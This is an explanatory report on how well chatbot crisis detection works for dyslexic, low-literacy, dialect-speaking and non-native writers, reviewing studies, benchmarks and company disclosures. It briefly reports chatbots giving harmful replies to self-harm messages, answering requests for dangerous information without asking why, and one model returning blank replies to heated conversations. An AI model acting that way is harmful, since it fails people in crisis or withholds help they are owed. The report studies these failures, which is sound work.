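# Whether crisis detection works for dyslexic, low-literacy, dialect-speaking and non-native users

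## How chatbots detect a crisis, and how people's writing differs

Crisis detection means judging from a person's writing whether they may be at risk of suicide, self-harm or another acute mental-health emergency. Companies that run general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude now build it into their products. When a chatbot detects a crisis, the user sees a helpline number or gets a more careful reply, but if it misses the crisis, it may respond as if the message were ordinary.

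Chatbots detect a crisis from what users write, and people write differently. A dyslexic user may misspell half the words in a message. Others rarely write and find it difficult, use a dialect such as African American English (AAE), write in a language they learned as adults, or mix two languages. Do chatbots detect a crisis equally well in all these kinds of writing, and are their replies equally good?

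Crisis detection is probably less reliable for dyslexic, low-literacy, dialect-speaking and non-native users. Companies publish little about how accuracy varies with the way a user writes, and few researchers have tested crisis detection on these groups. Most of the evidence comes from related tasks, such as filtering toxic comments and giving medical advice, where a different spelling, dialect or language can change a model's output even when the meaning stays the same. This evidence doesn't show how large the gap is in any current chatbot or, for some groups, whether missed crises or false alarms are more common.

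In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that around 0.15% of ChatGPT users active in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that about 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, according to ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly*, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* has since put the user base above 1 billion, which at the same rate would mean more than 1.5 million.

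OpenAI warns that these estimates may change materially as its methods improve. The estimates also include only the conversations that the company's measuring tools recognise. If the tools recognise distress less often in misspelled or mixed-language text, the estimates undercount the people who write that way.

### From message to reply

For example, Anthropic, which makes Claude, has published a protocol for suicide and self-harm risk. A user of Claude.ai, the company's consumer app, might type that they see no reason to go on.

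Software first splits the text into tokens, the units a language model takes as input, using a fixed set of possible tokens. A common word is usually a single token, but an unfamiliar spelling usually breaks into several, so the model receives a misspelled word in a different form from the correct one.

Two systems then assess the message. One is a crisis classifier, a model that scores messages or conversations for crisis risk. In a December 2025 post on user wellbeing, Anthropic describes its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations. It looks for more than first-person statements, because the protocol also covers users asking how to help someone else in distress, and fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm.

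Claude itself makes the second judgement. Anthropic trains the model to respond to distress with compassion and to point the user towards helplines, professionals or trusted friends and family. On Claude.ai, the instructions that Claude receives before every conversation add further guidance. This judgement produces no separate score and shows only in Claude's reply.

A classifier flags a message when the message's score exceeds a set threshold. The protocol does not give this threshold, but in *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude*, a help page for users, Anthropic says it would rather offer support to someone who does not need it than miss someone who does. This preference is a reason to set the threshold low.

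Once the classifier flags the conversation, a banner appears with links to crisis services. ThroughLine, which keeps a worldwide directory of verified helplines, supplies the links based on the user's location. In the United States they include the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline and Crisis Text Line. The user may also see a link to a digital safety plan, a short personal guide to warning signs, coping steps and people to call. The nonprofit Koko provides the plan in nine languages, but not yet in Hindi or Arabic, so a person whose message is flagged correctly may still face a language barrier after following the link.

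After showing the banner, the system does not show it again for about two hours. A short story with a suicidal character could trigger the banner at the start of a session. If the same user wrote about their own despair half an hour later, the banner would not reappear, and any further help in the chat would have to come from Claude's reply.

Having both a classifier and the chatbot assess messages gives some protection, since the chatbot may still reply well to a message the classifier misses. This protection is weaker than it looks because both systems work from the same text, so a spelling or idiom that makes one miss a crisis may well make the other miss it too. The protocol describes the classifier only for Anthropic's consumer application, so it provides little information about the many products that other companies build on Claude.

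Other companies divide the work differently. OpenAI trains ChatGPT itself to refer users to a helpline, according to *Helping people when they need it most*. The model directs American users to 988, British users to Samaritans and others to an international directory. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer by Saltz and Leibowicz (2026) for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, compared six developers' public policies as of February 2026. Google's Gemini redirected high-risk prompts to crisis resources without continuing the conversation. Meta offered developers Llama Guard, a guard model (a language model that labels messages as safe or unsafe under a general safety policy). One of its categories is suicide and self-harm, and each developer decides whether to use it. DeepSeek's terms of use did not mention the subject.

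Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company at that point that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to human support. OpenAI added a human step in May 2026. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets adult users name a friend or relative in advance. If automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this contact. Trained reviewers then read the case, and if they agree, the contact gets a brief message without any transcript. Both the automated monitoring and the reviewers therefore have to recognize the risk in the user's writing, and the reviewers also need to understand the user's dialect or language.

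ChatGPT also no longer relies on the current message alone. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), a model now writes short factual notes, called safety summaries, about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. This could help a user whose distress is hard to detect in any single message. It could also carry an error forward, since a sign that the system misses in one conversation will not be in the notes for later ones.

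### Counting the errors

Four terms describe how well such a system performs, and one example is enough to define them. Suppose a classifier reads 100,000 messages and 100 of them show real risk. (That is twice the rate in OpenAI's estimate, but it keeps the numbers round.)

Suppose a classifier screens 100,000 messages, of which 100 are real crisis messages. Sensitivity is the share of crisis messages that the classifier flags. At 95% sensitivity, it flags 95 of the 100 and misses 5. The miss rate is one minus sensitivity, here 5%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-crisis messages that the classifier wrongly flags. If that rate is 2%, it wrongly flags 1,998 of the other 99,900 messages. Specificity is the share of non-crisis messages that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 98%.

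| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No risk | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |

Fewer than one in twenty of the flagged messages indicate a real crisis. This is because crises are rare, and it would be true even of quite a good classifier. OpenAI makes the same point in a footnote to its estimate, comparing detection to a medical test. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

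The fourth term is the threshold. Lowering it catches more real crises but also produces more false alarms. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the flag triggers. The user can dismiss an unneeded banner with a click, but an alert sent to a relative by mistake is much worse, and so may be a refusal, in which the chatbot declines to answer the user's request.

Now suppose the same classifier reaches only 80% sensitivity for one group of writers. This could happen unintentionally if misspellings lower a message's score. With a threshold of 0.5, a message in standard spelling might score 0.6 and trigger the banner, while the same message with several misspellings scores 0.45 and does not. For every 100 real crisis messages from that group, the classifier would miss 20 instead of 5. If the group writes a tenth of all crisis messages, overall sensitivity would fall only from 95% to 93.5%,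 so the problem would be easy to overlook in the overall figure.

People in distress often write more than once, so a classifier that misses one message may still catch a later one. If misses were independent, a classifier with 80% sensitivity would miss two crisis messages in a row only 4% of the time. But people tend to use similar spelling and grammar from one message to the next. Misses caused by the way someone writes will therefore tend to affect the same people repeatedly, and extra messages will help detect fewer of them than this calculation suggests.

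### What marks each kind of writing

The signs of suicide risk in text are mostly matters of wording. Some are explicit statements of wanting to die. Others are hints, and Saltz and Leibowicz highlight two from the clinical literature, feeling like a burden on others and feeling cut off from them. They also mention subtler cues, including heavier use of personal pronouns, the use of adjectives and adverbs, and emotional words. Someone can express any of these in non-standard English, but the wording will differ from what is most common in a classifier's training data.

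A plain version of a crisis message might read, "I don't want to be here anymore. Everyone would be better off without me." The messages below are also invented, and each expresses something close to this.

Dyslexia is a learning difficulty that mainly affects accurate and fluent reading and spelling. It is not a measure of intelligence, and a dyslexic writer may have a wide vocabulary. Dyslexic writers typically spell words by sound, drop or swap letters, and spell the same word two ways in one message. A dyslexic user might write, "i dont wont to be hear anymore, evreyone wuold be beter of without me". Some of these mistakes are easy to spot, but real-word errors, which are misspellings that happen to be other correct words, are harder to catch. A basic spell-checker misses "wont" for "want", "hear" for "here" and "of" for "off". The first two change half the words in "want to be here",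 the phrase that carries the meaning. Autocorrect can add more real-word errors by replacing a misspelling with the wrong word before the user presses send.

Low-literacy writing comes from adults who had little schooling, or who went to school but never became comfortable with writing. Their spelling can look much like dyslexic spelling, and it may be impossible to tell the two apart from a single line. The bigger difference is often length. Messages tend to be short, in common words, with little punctuation and little explanation of what has happened: "im so tird i cant do it no more no body wil mis me". A classifier then has few words to work with, and several of them are misspelled. Some people dictate their messages instead, and speech recognition adds other mistakes.

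Dialects have their own rules, so their features are not errors to correct. Many, though not all, Black Americans speak African American English (AAE). A speaker might type "I be feeling like ain't nobody gon miss me", which in standard English is roughly "I often feel that nobody is going to miss me". "Ain't nobody" is an ordinary AAE negative, and "gon" marks the future. The word "be" marks something habitual, so a reader who mistakes "I be feeling" for an error in "I'm feeling" misses that the feeling keeps coming back, which matters for judging risk. Differences in vocabulary can also make a harmless message look alarming. People who write "I'm dead" online, including many who don't speak AAE, often mean that they are laughing. Scottish, Nigerian and Indian English, among many others, also have their own rules and vocabulary.

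People writing in a second language often leave out articles, misuse tenses and prepositions, and translate phrases literally, as in "Since long time I have not force for continue. My family will be more calm without me." Every word is correctly spelled English, but the phrasing is unusual, though a Spanish or Italian speaker would find it natural. "More calm without me" expresses the sense of being a burden without using any of the phrases English speakers normally use for it.

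Many multilingual people mix languages or varieties within one message or conversation, which linguists call code-switching. Code-switched text is often also romanised, meaning that a language is written in Latin letters instead of its usual script. A Hindi and English speaker might write "yaar ab aur nahi hota, so tired, kisi ko farak nahi padega if I'm gone", which means roughly "friend, I can't do this any more, so tired, it won't matter to anyone if I'm gone". Romanised Hindi has no single agreed spelling, so "farak" could also be "fark" or "farq". An English-only classifier would recognise only "so tired" and "if I'm gone".

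These groups overlap. An AAE speaker can be dyslexic, and an immigrant who had few years of school may write a second language with the spelling habits of low literacy. Many people in every group write entirely standard text, either always or when they use a spell-checker or take special care in typing to a machine. People outside these groups also misspell words when they are exhausted, upset or typing on a phone, so nobody can reliably tell from a message which group its writer belongs to. A test that adds random typos to clean sentences measures how a model handles typos. Dyslexic people's errors follow their own patterns, so the model may work better or worse for them than the test result suggests.

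## Published accuracy, and the groups it covers

The two studies with the highest published scores for crisis detection don't give separate results for people who misspell words, speak a dialect or write in a second language. In one, a purpose-built filter caught 99% of the crisis messages in its makers' test. In the other, the makers of Ash, a chatbot for mental-health support, checked 20,000 real conversations and found only three in which a user mentioned self-harm and got no crisis resources. Each test's design still allows some cautious conclusions about these groups.

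### Detection in test messages

*An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (Nelson, Wong and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of the 99% filter. Verily Life Sciences, a health technology company, built the filter, which is a language model with detailed clinical instructions. It first checks whether a message shows a crisis, then classifies the type.

The researchers used language models to write 1,800 test messages. Half were crisis messages: 100 for each of eight types, including suicide, self-harm, psychosis and abuse, and 100 that mixed several types. The other half were ordinary health messages on topics such as appointments, insurance and lab results. Two clinicians labelled all the messages. The filter missed 9 of the 900 crisis messages and wrongly flagged 7 of the 900 ordinary ones. It was a little less reliable at identifying the type of crisis. Among the messages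 it had flagged, sensitivity ranged from 91.7% to 99.2% across types, and specificity was at least 97.8% for every type.

For comparison, Nelson and colleagues ran two general-purpose tools, an OpenAI moderation model and an NVIDIA guard model, on the same messages. They also tested all three on 794 human-written messages from an NVIDIA safety dataset.

| | Sensitivity, simulated messages | Specificity, simulated messages | Sensitivity, human-written messages | Specificity, human-written messages |
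|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verily filter | 99.0% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 85.9% |
| OpenAI moderation model | 41.9% | 99.9% | 88.2% | 89.9% |
| NVIDIA guard model | 75.9% | 75.6% | 90.7% | 88.6% |

The OpenAI model caught 41.9% of the crisis messages, partly because its categories do not cover every type of crisis that Verily included. A developer who relied on it alone would still miss most of these messages, including more than nine in ten of some types.

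The simulated test was also fairly easy, because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the risk outright and non-crisis messages, such as a question about an insurance bill, were easy to tell apart from a suicide threat. The Verily filter's false-positive rate rose from 0.8% on the simulated messages to 14.1% on the human-written ones.

Ordinary writing mistakes caused this filter to miss few crisis messages. Nelson and colleagues give no separate score for messages with errors, but their totals set a limit. About 57% of the crisis messages, or roughly 509, had some error in spelling, grammar, punctuation, capitalisation or spacing. The filter missed nine crisis messages in all, so even if all nine contained errors, it missed at most 1.8% of the messages with errors.

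That is good news for people who type carelessly, but it is weaker evidence about dyslexic users. A missing capital letter counts as an error here, and the researchers' examples of misspellings are "definately", "recieve" and "seperate". These are among the most common misspellings in English, so they probably appeared many times in a language model's training data. A message like "i dont wont to be hear anymore" is harder, because the wrong words are real words. The calculation also works only for a filter with very few misses. The OpenAI model missed 523 crisis messages, and the published totals don't show whether misspelled ones were over-represented among them.

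### Misses that nobody counts

Test messages contain only the wording that their writers, human or machine, came up with. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) instead examined real conversations between Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, and users who had agreed to research use. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot AI.

Like Claude, Ash combines a classifier, which triggers a banner with crisis resources, with the chatbot's own judgement.

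Clinicians could not realistically read 20,000 conversations, so the researchers narrowed them down with an AI judge, a language model instructed to look for suicidal thoughts and self-harm. They ran the judge four times on every conversation. Clinicians then read only the conversations that the judge had flagged and the classifier had not. For the first 10,000 conversations, one flag in four runs was enough. For the second 10,000, at least three were required.

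| | September 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Judge flagged | 576 | 224 |
| Judge and classifier both flagged | 300 | 156 |
| Only the judge flagged, so clinicians read | 276 | 68 |
| Clinicians confirmed a risk | 45 | 35 |
| Ash gave no crisis resources either | 3 | 0 |

The classifier alone did not do especially well, catching at most 85% of the conversations with real risk. Clinicians confirmed real risk in 80 conversations it had missed. They did not check the 456 that the judge and classifier both flagged, but even if all 456 were real, the classifier caught 456 of 536. The chatbot gave crisis resources in 77 of the 80 conversations the classifier missed.

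Stamatis and colleagues get a failure rate of 0.38% by dividing the remaining three failures by all 800 conversations that the judge flagged. Clinicians found no risk in 264 of those conversations, so the rate among conversations with real risk is at least 0.56%, which is still low.

Context can sometimes make up for wording that is new to a classifier, which is encouraging for people whose writing is unusual. One user had explained a private code of shapes and colours for self-harm and suicidal thoughts. When the user later wrote only in this code, the classifier missed it, but the chatbot recognised the meaning and gave crisis resources. Context did not always help. In one of the three failures, the only sign of risk was the abbreviation "SH" in the user's last message.

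The study's main weakness is how it counts misses. No clinician read a conversation that both the judge and the classifier failed to flag.

The system looks more accurate for a group the more often the judge misreads that group's writing, because clinicians find only the missed conversations that the judge flags. Suppose dyslexic users have 100 conversations with real risk, and the classifier misses 20 of them. If the judge flags all 20, clinicians will find all 20. But if the spellings that misled the classifier also mislead the judge, and it flags only 5, clinicians will find 5 and the classifier will seem to have missed 5 conversations instead of 20.

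Stamatis and colleagues call their failure rate a lower bound for this reason. The stricter rule for December could have missed more failures, since clinicians did not read conversations that the judge flagged only once or twice. The fall from three failures to none is therefore weak evidence that Ash improved. A better check would have clinicians also read a random sample of conversations that neither system flagged, though the sample would have to be large because real risk is rare.

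*Between Help and Harm* (JMIR Mental Health, 2026), an audit of chatbots' replies, has a similar gap. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues sampled 2,046 messages from 12 public datasets of counselling transcripts, support-forum posts and synthetic conversations. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini sorted each message into one of six types of crisis or "no crisis". Five models then answered every message three times, and gpt-4o-mini scored each reply from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate), using criteria that psychologists and other experts had written for that type of crisis.

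Harmful replies were rare overall, from 0.26% for gpt-5-nano to 2.79% for grok-4-fast, but about 60% of the messages were labeled "no crisis", which lowers these averages. On messages about self-harm, 17.5% of grok-4-fast's replies were harmful, compared with 4.8% for llama-4-scout and 2.9% for gpt-4o-mini. Gpt-5-nano's rate was at most 1.2% in every category. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so these rates are for older chatbots. When someone asked for dangerous information without saying why, the models often just answered. This was the most common serious failure, and it was probably not specific to these models.

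If gpt-4o-mini labels a crisis message "no crisis" because of its spelling or grammar, it will then score the replies by the criteria for ordinary messages, and a friendly reply that doesn't address the danger can get full marks. The researchers checked gpt-4o-mini's labels against those of four experts on 206 other messages, and its labels agreed with the experts' slightly more than the experts' agreed with each other. This supports its labels on average, but the check did not separate messages by writing style.

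Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues also removed "low-quality entries such as incomplete Reddit-style posts" before sampling. This is a normal way to clean data, but it may have removed some of the short, fragmentary messages that people with low literacy tend to write.

### From recognition to a useful reply

Spotting a crisis is only useful if the chatbot then helps. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, TIME, October 2026) reports that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to resources. The article appears to be based on DistressBench, a test from the company Scale AI with the same main finding.

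*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations in English. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side. For each conversation, they also edited a checklist of what a good reply should do, such as naming the 988 helpline, usually with about ten items. Three AI judges decided which items each reply met. With items weighted by importance, the median model met 71.4% of the checklist and the best met 88.4%.

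When models fully recognised a crisis, they missed at least one item about resources 35.3% of the time. In a random sample of 200 conversations with such a miss, 94.5% still offered some route to human help, though often a generic one. The other 5.5% offered none, which works out at about 2% of all the conversations in which a model fully recognised the crisis.

Another study suggests that basic referrals are now routine. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) covers 2,550 conversations about suicidal thoughts with 17 chatbots. The chatbot's first reply included a referral in 99.7% of these conversations, and nearly all of the referrals named a specific resource. About 73% of first replies also asked about the user's safety.

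If chatbots nearly always offer help once they recognise a crisis, the bigger worry for people with unusual writing is that the chatbot won't recognise theirs. In DistressBench, the best model met 93.3% of the checklist items about recognising distress, the median model met 82.5%, and Llama 4 Maverick met 20.2%. If unusual spelling made recognition slightly worse, it might matter little for the best model but a lot for one that already often misses distress in clear English.

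DistressBench cannot show whether such an effect exists. The clinicians were told to write like distressed users, with imperfect syntax and everyday words. An example message in the paper is all in lower case and includes the question "whats even the point of trying anymore". It is easy to read, and its spelling is far from that of a severely dyslexic writer. The researchers found almost no difference in scores between under-18s (70.7%) and adults (71.0%), but they have no labels for spelling, dialect or first language, so nobody can use the published data to compare scores for those groups.

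The scoring may also favour replies that are too long for some users. Longer replies tended to meet more of the checklist. The top model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, wrote a median of 747 words per reply, against 320 for the typical model, and a statistical adjustment for length moved it from first place to seventh. Rein and colleagues warn that this adjustment probably goes too far, since naming a helpline or making a safety plan takes words. But 747 words is a lot to read for someone in crisis who finds reading difficult. A shorter reply with the helpline in its first line might help that person more, even if it scored lower.

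Claude Fable 5 returned a blank final reply in up to 7.5% of attempts through the service the researchers used to reach it. Blanks were most common when the conversation escalated (34.2%) and rare when the user described suicidal thoughts or plans (0.8%). The researchers could not tell whether the filter responsible belonged to Anthropic or to that service, and people using Claude's own app may never encounter it. The next version, Fable 5.1, returned blanks in 1.7% of attempts.

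The filter seems to have responded to a heated tone more than to danger. Such a filter could also misjudge people whose ordinary writing it classifies as angry or abrupt. The study did not test this.

### What companies publish, and what the law asks

Chatbots seem to be getting better at crisis detection overall. Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) describes tests by the research lab Transluce, which adjusted its simulated users to resemble real people talking to AI models. Axios also cites research finding that leading chatbots are improving on overt signs of suicidal intent but still struggle with subtle cues over longer periods. Second-language writers could benefit less from this progress, since a model may treat even a direct statement as a subtle cue if the phrasing is unusual, as in "My family will be more calm without me".

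Companies report their own tests in system cards, which they publish alongside new models. In its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic reports some regressions in how the models responded to users discussing suicide and self-harm. The company says it largely dealt with these by updating the instructions Claude receives on claude.ai.

That fix does not automatically reach products that other companies build on Claude with their own instructions. According to the Claude Opus 5 card, Anthropic found a similar difference for harmful requests in general, which the model handled better with the claude.ai safety instructions than without any. People who use Claude through another company's app may therefore get a different standard of care, however they write.

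DistressBench tested every model on the same conversations, so its scores allow a rough comparison between companies. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra scored 76.4%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.6% and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 68.9%. The scores cover the whole reply, so they are not detection rates, and they apply only to the versions tested.

Results for particular groups of writers are harder to find for any of these models. One recent Anthropic system card has separate headings for suicide and self-harm and for disordered eating, but its safeguards chapter has none for dialect, spelling or literacy. The chapter's bias section covers political even-handedness, election integrity and a standard question-answering test for social stereotypes. Those tests examine what Claude says about people and politics, so a model could pass them all and still misunderstand a crisis message written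 in African American English.

Anthropic also tests Claude on real conversations, which should include more natural spelling than invented ones. Its post on user wellbeing describes asking a newer model to continue conversations in which users had expressed mental-health struggles to older Claude models. This is a hard test because, as Anthropic notes, the newer model treats the earlier replies as its own and tries to stay consistent with them. Users had chosen to share these conversations through a feedback button. People who struggle to read or write may use that button less often, which would leave their messages under-represented.

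Most of this evidence is also limited to English, including the Verily test, the JMIR audit and DistressBench. The Partnership on AI primer by Saltz and Leibowicz also covers only English. Nelson and colleagues suggest that their results might carry over to other languages, because language models often transfer well between them, but they did not test this. Even a correct detection may lead to the wrong help. When Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues ran their tests outside the United States, the models still commonly gave American helplines.

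Two US state laws now require a crisis protocol, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page from the app maker Veisund. This alone does not require companies to measure how well the protocol works for different groups. Requiring them to publish the number of crisis referrals would not reveal unequal detection either, because a missed message does not lead to a referral. To show whether a chatbot serves these groups equally well, a company would have to publish its miss rate for each group.

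## Dyslexic and low-literacy spelling

The largest current models can read most misspelled words, so a dyslexic user's spelling often won't prevent them from detecting a crisis. The risk is greater with small models, which companies often use as crisis classifiers, and with misspellings that form another word. It is unknown how often either leads to a missed crisis. A search of computer-science preprints found no test of crisis detection on dyslexic people's writing, though medical journals may have published one. The closest evidence comes from research on translation, voice-assistant requests and hospital notes.

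### What a misspelling changes

The examples below show three ways to misspell the message "i feel hopeless" and how each affects a simple keyword rule and a language model.

| Message | Error | Does a rule for "hopeless" match? | What a language model receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| i feel hopeless | None | Yes | A familiar word |
| i feel hoaplis | Spelled by sound | No | Several short pieces, unrelated to hope |
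| i feel hopelses | Two letters swapped | No | Several pieces, perhaps including "hope" |
| i feel hope less | Split into two real words | No | Two familiar words with another meaning |

A keyword rule is the simplest kind of detector, and a single wrong letter makes it miss a word. Longer phrases are even easier to miss, because every word has to be spelled correctly. If a writer misspells 15% of their words at random, a rule that looks for "better off without me" will miss the phrase 48% of the time (1 − 0.85⁴).

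Models that count words have a similar weakness. *Evaluating robustness of language models for chief complaint extraction from patient-generated text* (2019) compared one with a model based on BERT, an early language model, at sorting patients' descriptions of their symptoms. The BERT model classed "i have had a headche for two days" as a headache and "stomic pain" as abdominal pain. The word-counting model chose "cough" and "back pain". When it didn't recognise the key word, it tended to choose a common complaint. These are only a few examples, made up by the researchers, but the pattern is worrying for crisis detection because the most common answer there by far is "no crisis".

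Misspellings first cause problems for a language model in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives an example in which "young" is a single token, but the typo "youneg" is split into "you" and "neg", neither of which is related in meaning to "young".

Tokenizers also split many correctly spelled words, so splitting is not a problem in itself. In an example from *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), "bury" becomes "b" and "ury". The model has to infer a split word from its pieces whether or not the word is spelled correctly.

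Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested how well models do this using words that Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, normally receives as one token. In one test they split each word into two to five pieces without changing any letters. In another they added a typo by swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting one or inserting one. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and after each layer the researchers checked whether the model's internal state at the last piece matched the original word.

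Words cut into pieces but spelled correctly had a match in at least one layer 93.2% of the time, compared with 66% for words with a typo. The wrong letters therefore prevented many more matches than the cutting did. *Tokenization Falling Short* (2024) also found that language models are more sensitive to changed letters than to changed pieces.

Llama 2 may have understood more than two-thirds of the misspelled words, because the method looks in only one place and could miss meaning stored elsewhere. Newer and larger models probably do better. But each word had just one small typo, while a sound-based spelling like "hoaplis" changes several letters at once.

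It also matters which word the writer misspells. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) tested BERT on tasks that included judging whether a text was positive or negative, and found that typos in the most informative words did the most harm. In "i feel hopeless", only "hopeless" expresses distress. A longer message usually repeats the feeling in other words, so the model may still detect it when one word is misspelled.

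Real-word errors cause a different problem because every token is familiar. The message "i feel hope less", for example, seems to describe having a little less hope than before. Some real-word errors reverse the meaning, as when "i am not safe" becomes "i am now safe". Nobody could recover the intended meaning from that sentence alone, so a chatbot would need the rest of the conversation or would have to ask.

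Context usually helps identify the intended word. In *Typoglycemia under the Hood*, Sperduti and Moreo (2025) took about 2.6 million sentences containing a word that differs from another only in the order of its inner letters, as "form" does from "from". They hid that word and had BERT choose between the candidates, which it did correctly 96.6% of the time. But the test was easier than reading a dyslexic person's message, because BERT had a marked gap to fill, a shortlist of candidates, and correct spelling everywhere else. In a real message, nothing marks the wrong word, and the words around it may be wrong too.

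### Typing slips and dyslexic errors

Researchers usually create misspellings with a program that swaps, deletes, adds or replaces letters at random. Some programs imitate a finger landing on the key next to the right one. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) explains that linguists distinguish mistakes, which come from tiredness or carelessness, from errors, which come from not knowing the correct form. Random edits imitate mistakes, so they are a reasonable model of someone typing quickly on a phone but a poor one of someone who struggles to link sounds to letters.

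Besides spelling by sound, dyslexic writers tend to confuse vowels and make errors where the parts of a word join. In *Beyond Detection*, Rose and Chakraborty (2026) trained a model to classify whether a misspelling came from a dyslexic writer, given the misspelled word and its correct form. It was right 93% of the time on writers whose work was not in the training data. The most useful clues were sound-based spellings and vowel confusions, which random edits rarely produce, so results for random typos may not apply to dyslexic spelling.

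The same result is a reason for caution when testing chatbots on real conversations, because a company could use a model like this to guess which of its users are dyslexic. Rose and Chakraborty are concerned about this kind of covert screening.

*Lost in Translation* (Price and Wu, 2025) cites an estimate that real-word errors make up 17% of dyslexic people's writing errors. Ordinary writers make them too, and Rose and Chakraborty give the example of mixing up homophones such as "hear" and "here".

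Training data also contains little dyslexic writing. Dyslexia affects an estimated 10% to 17% of English speakers, but Price and Wu cite another estimate that dyslexic writing makes up 0.005% of text on the web. This is partly because many dyslexic people spend extra time proofreading what they write in public, or avoid writing altogether. Someone in distress may not proofread their messages to a chatbot at all, so those messages could contain much heavier misspelling than the model's training data.

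### How translation software handles dyslexic text

In August 2024, Price and Wu tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the translation tools of Amazon (AWS), Google and Microsoft (Azure) on dyslexic-style English. Translation is a useful test of understanding because software that misreads a sentence will usually translate it wrongly.

They started from a standard set of English sentences with French translations, and used a program to add three types of error.

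| Type of error | Original | With the error |
|---|---|---|
| Letter confusion | volunteers | wolunteers |
| Homophone | looking into one | looking into won |
| Commonly confused word | just not sustainable | just knot sustainable |

The program followed earlier research on dyslexic writing. For example, it rarely changed the first letter of a word or two letters in the same word. For the third type, it used a list of around 6,000 pairs of words that dyslexic people often confuse.

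The main measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 1 by how closely its wording matches a reference translation. With correct spelling, the services scored between 0.429 (GPT-3.5) and 0.469 (Google), close to the best published results. As the share of altered words rose, every service's score fell in a nearly straight line. GPT-3.5's score fell the least and Azure's fell the most. For every service except Azure, real-word errors lowered the score more than letter confusion did.

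BLEU scores can fall when only the wording changes, so Price and Wu also measured whether the meaning stayed the same. The meaning scores fell less, but the drop was still statistically significant when 20% of the words had errors. This rate is realistic, since the studies they drew on suggest that dyslexic writers get about 10% to 20% of their words wrong.

The services also failed in different ways. Google and Azure often copied misspelled words into the French, where a reader could see that something had gone wrong. GPT-3.5 sometimes produced a fluent sentence with a different meaning. When "it" became "ti" in "The technology is there to do it", its French version was about technology hitting something head on. Price and Wu point out that dyslexic users may find this kind of mistake especially hard to notice. In a crisis conversation, the equivalent would be a fluent, friendly reply based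 on a misreading of the user's message.

To check these results against real writing, Price and Wu collected 170 sentences from a Reddit forum about dyslexia. One includes the phrase "I got of to a good stare", which has two real-word errors in seven words. They corrected the sentences by hand, changing 15.3% of the words, and compared translations of the original and corrected versions. All four services translated the two versions differently. The wording changed most in GPT-3.5's translations, and the meaning changed most in Amazon's. Price and Wu publish no scores for this part, so the size of the effect is unclear. The comparison may also understate the problem, because autocorrect had probably removed some errors before the users posted.

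These results probably exaggerate the danger for crisis detection in one way. A translator has to get every word right, while a crisis classifier makes a single judgement about the whole message and can miss a few words and still be correct. A message such as "evreyone wuold be beter of without me" still contains "without me", and a good model may need little more. But misspellings matter more when the risk depends on a single word. A classifier that reads "not" as "knot" loses the word that distinguishes "I am not safe" from "I am safe".

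### Small models and large ones

A company that wants a fast, cheap crisis classifier may build it on a small open-weight model, which anyone can download. Ganesh, Dozier and Seals (2026) tested 41 such models in *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification*. Each model labelled 500 requests to a voice assistant, such as a request to set an alarm, by choosing from a list of 60 labels. It then labelled the same requests with random typos added.

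Among the 28 models that did reasonably well on the original text, typos lowered accuracy by anywhere from 1.3 to 25.9 percentage points. These four show the range:

| Model | Accuracy, original text | Drop with typos (points) | Accuracy with typos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 62.4% | 1.3 | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.2% | 6.9 | 57.3% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 71.8% | 11.7 | 60.1% |
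| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 51.8% | 25.9 | 25.9% |

Qwen2-7B-Instruct was the most accurate model on the original text, but it lost about nine times as many points to typos as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A developer choosing between them on ordinary test scores would pick the one that typos affect more. The four models are similar in size, so size doesn't explain the difference.

Ganesh and colleagues generated only one set of random typos, and another set might change the models' ranking. Their task also differs from crisis detection, because choosing among 60 labels leaves more room for error than a yes-or-no decision. But the practical lesson should apply to both. High accuracy on clean text doesn't show that a classifier can handle misspellings, so a company needs to test that separately.

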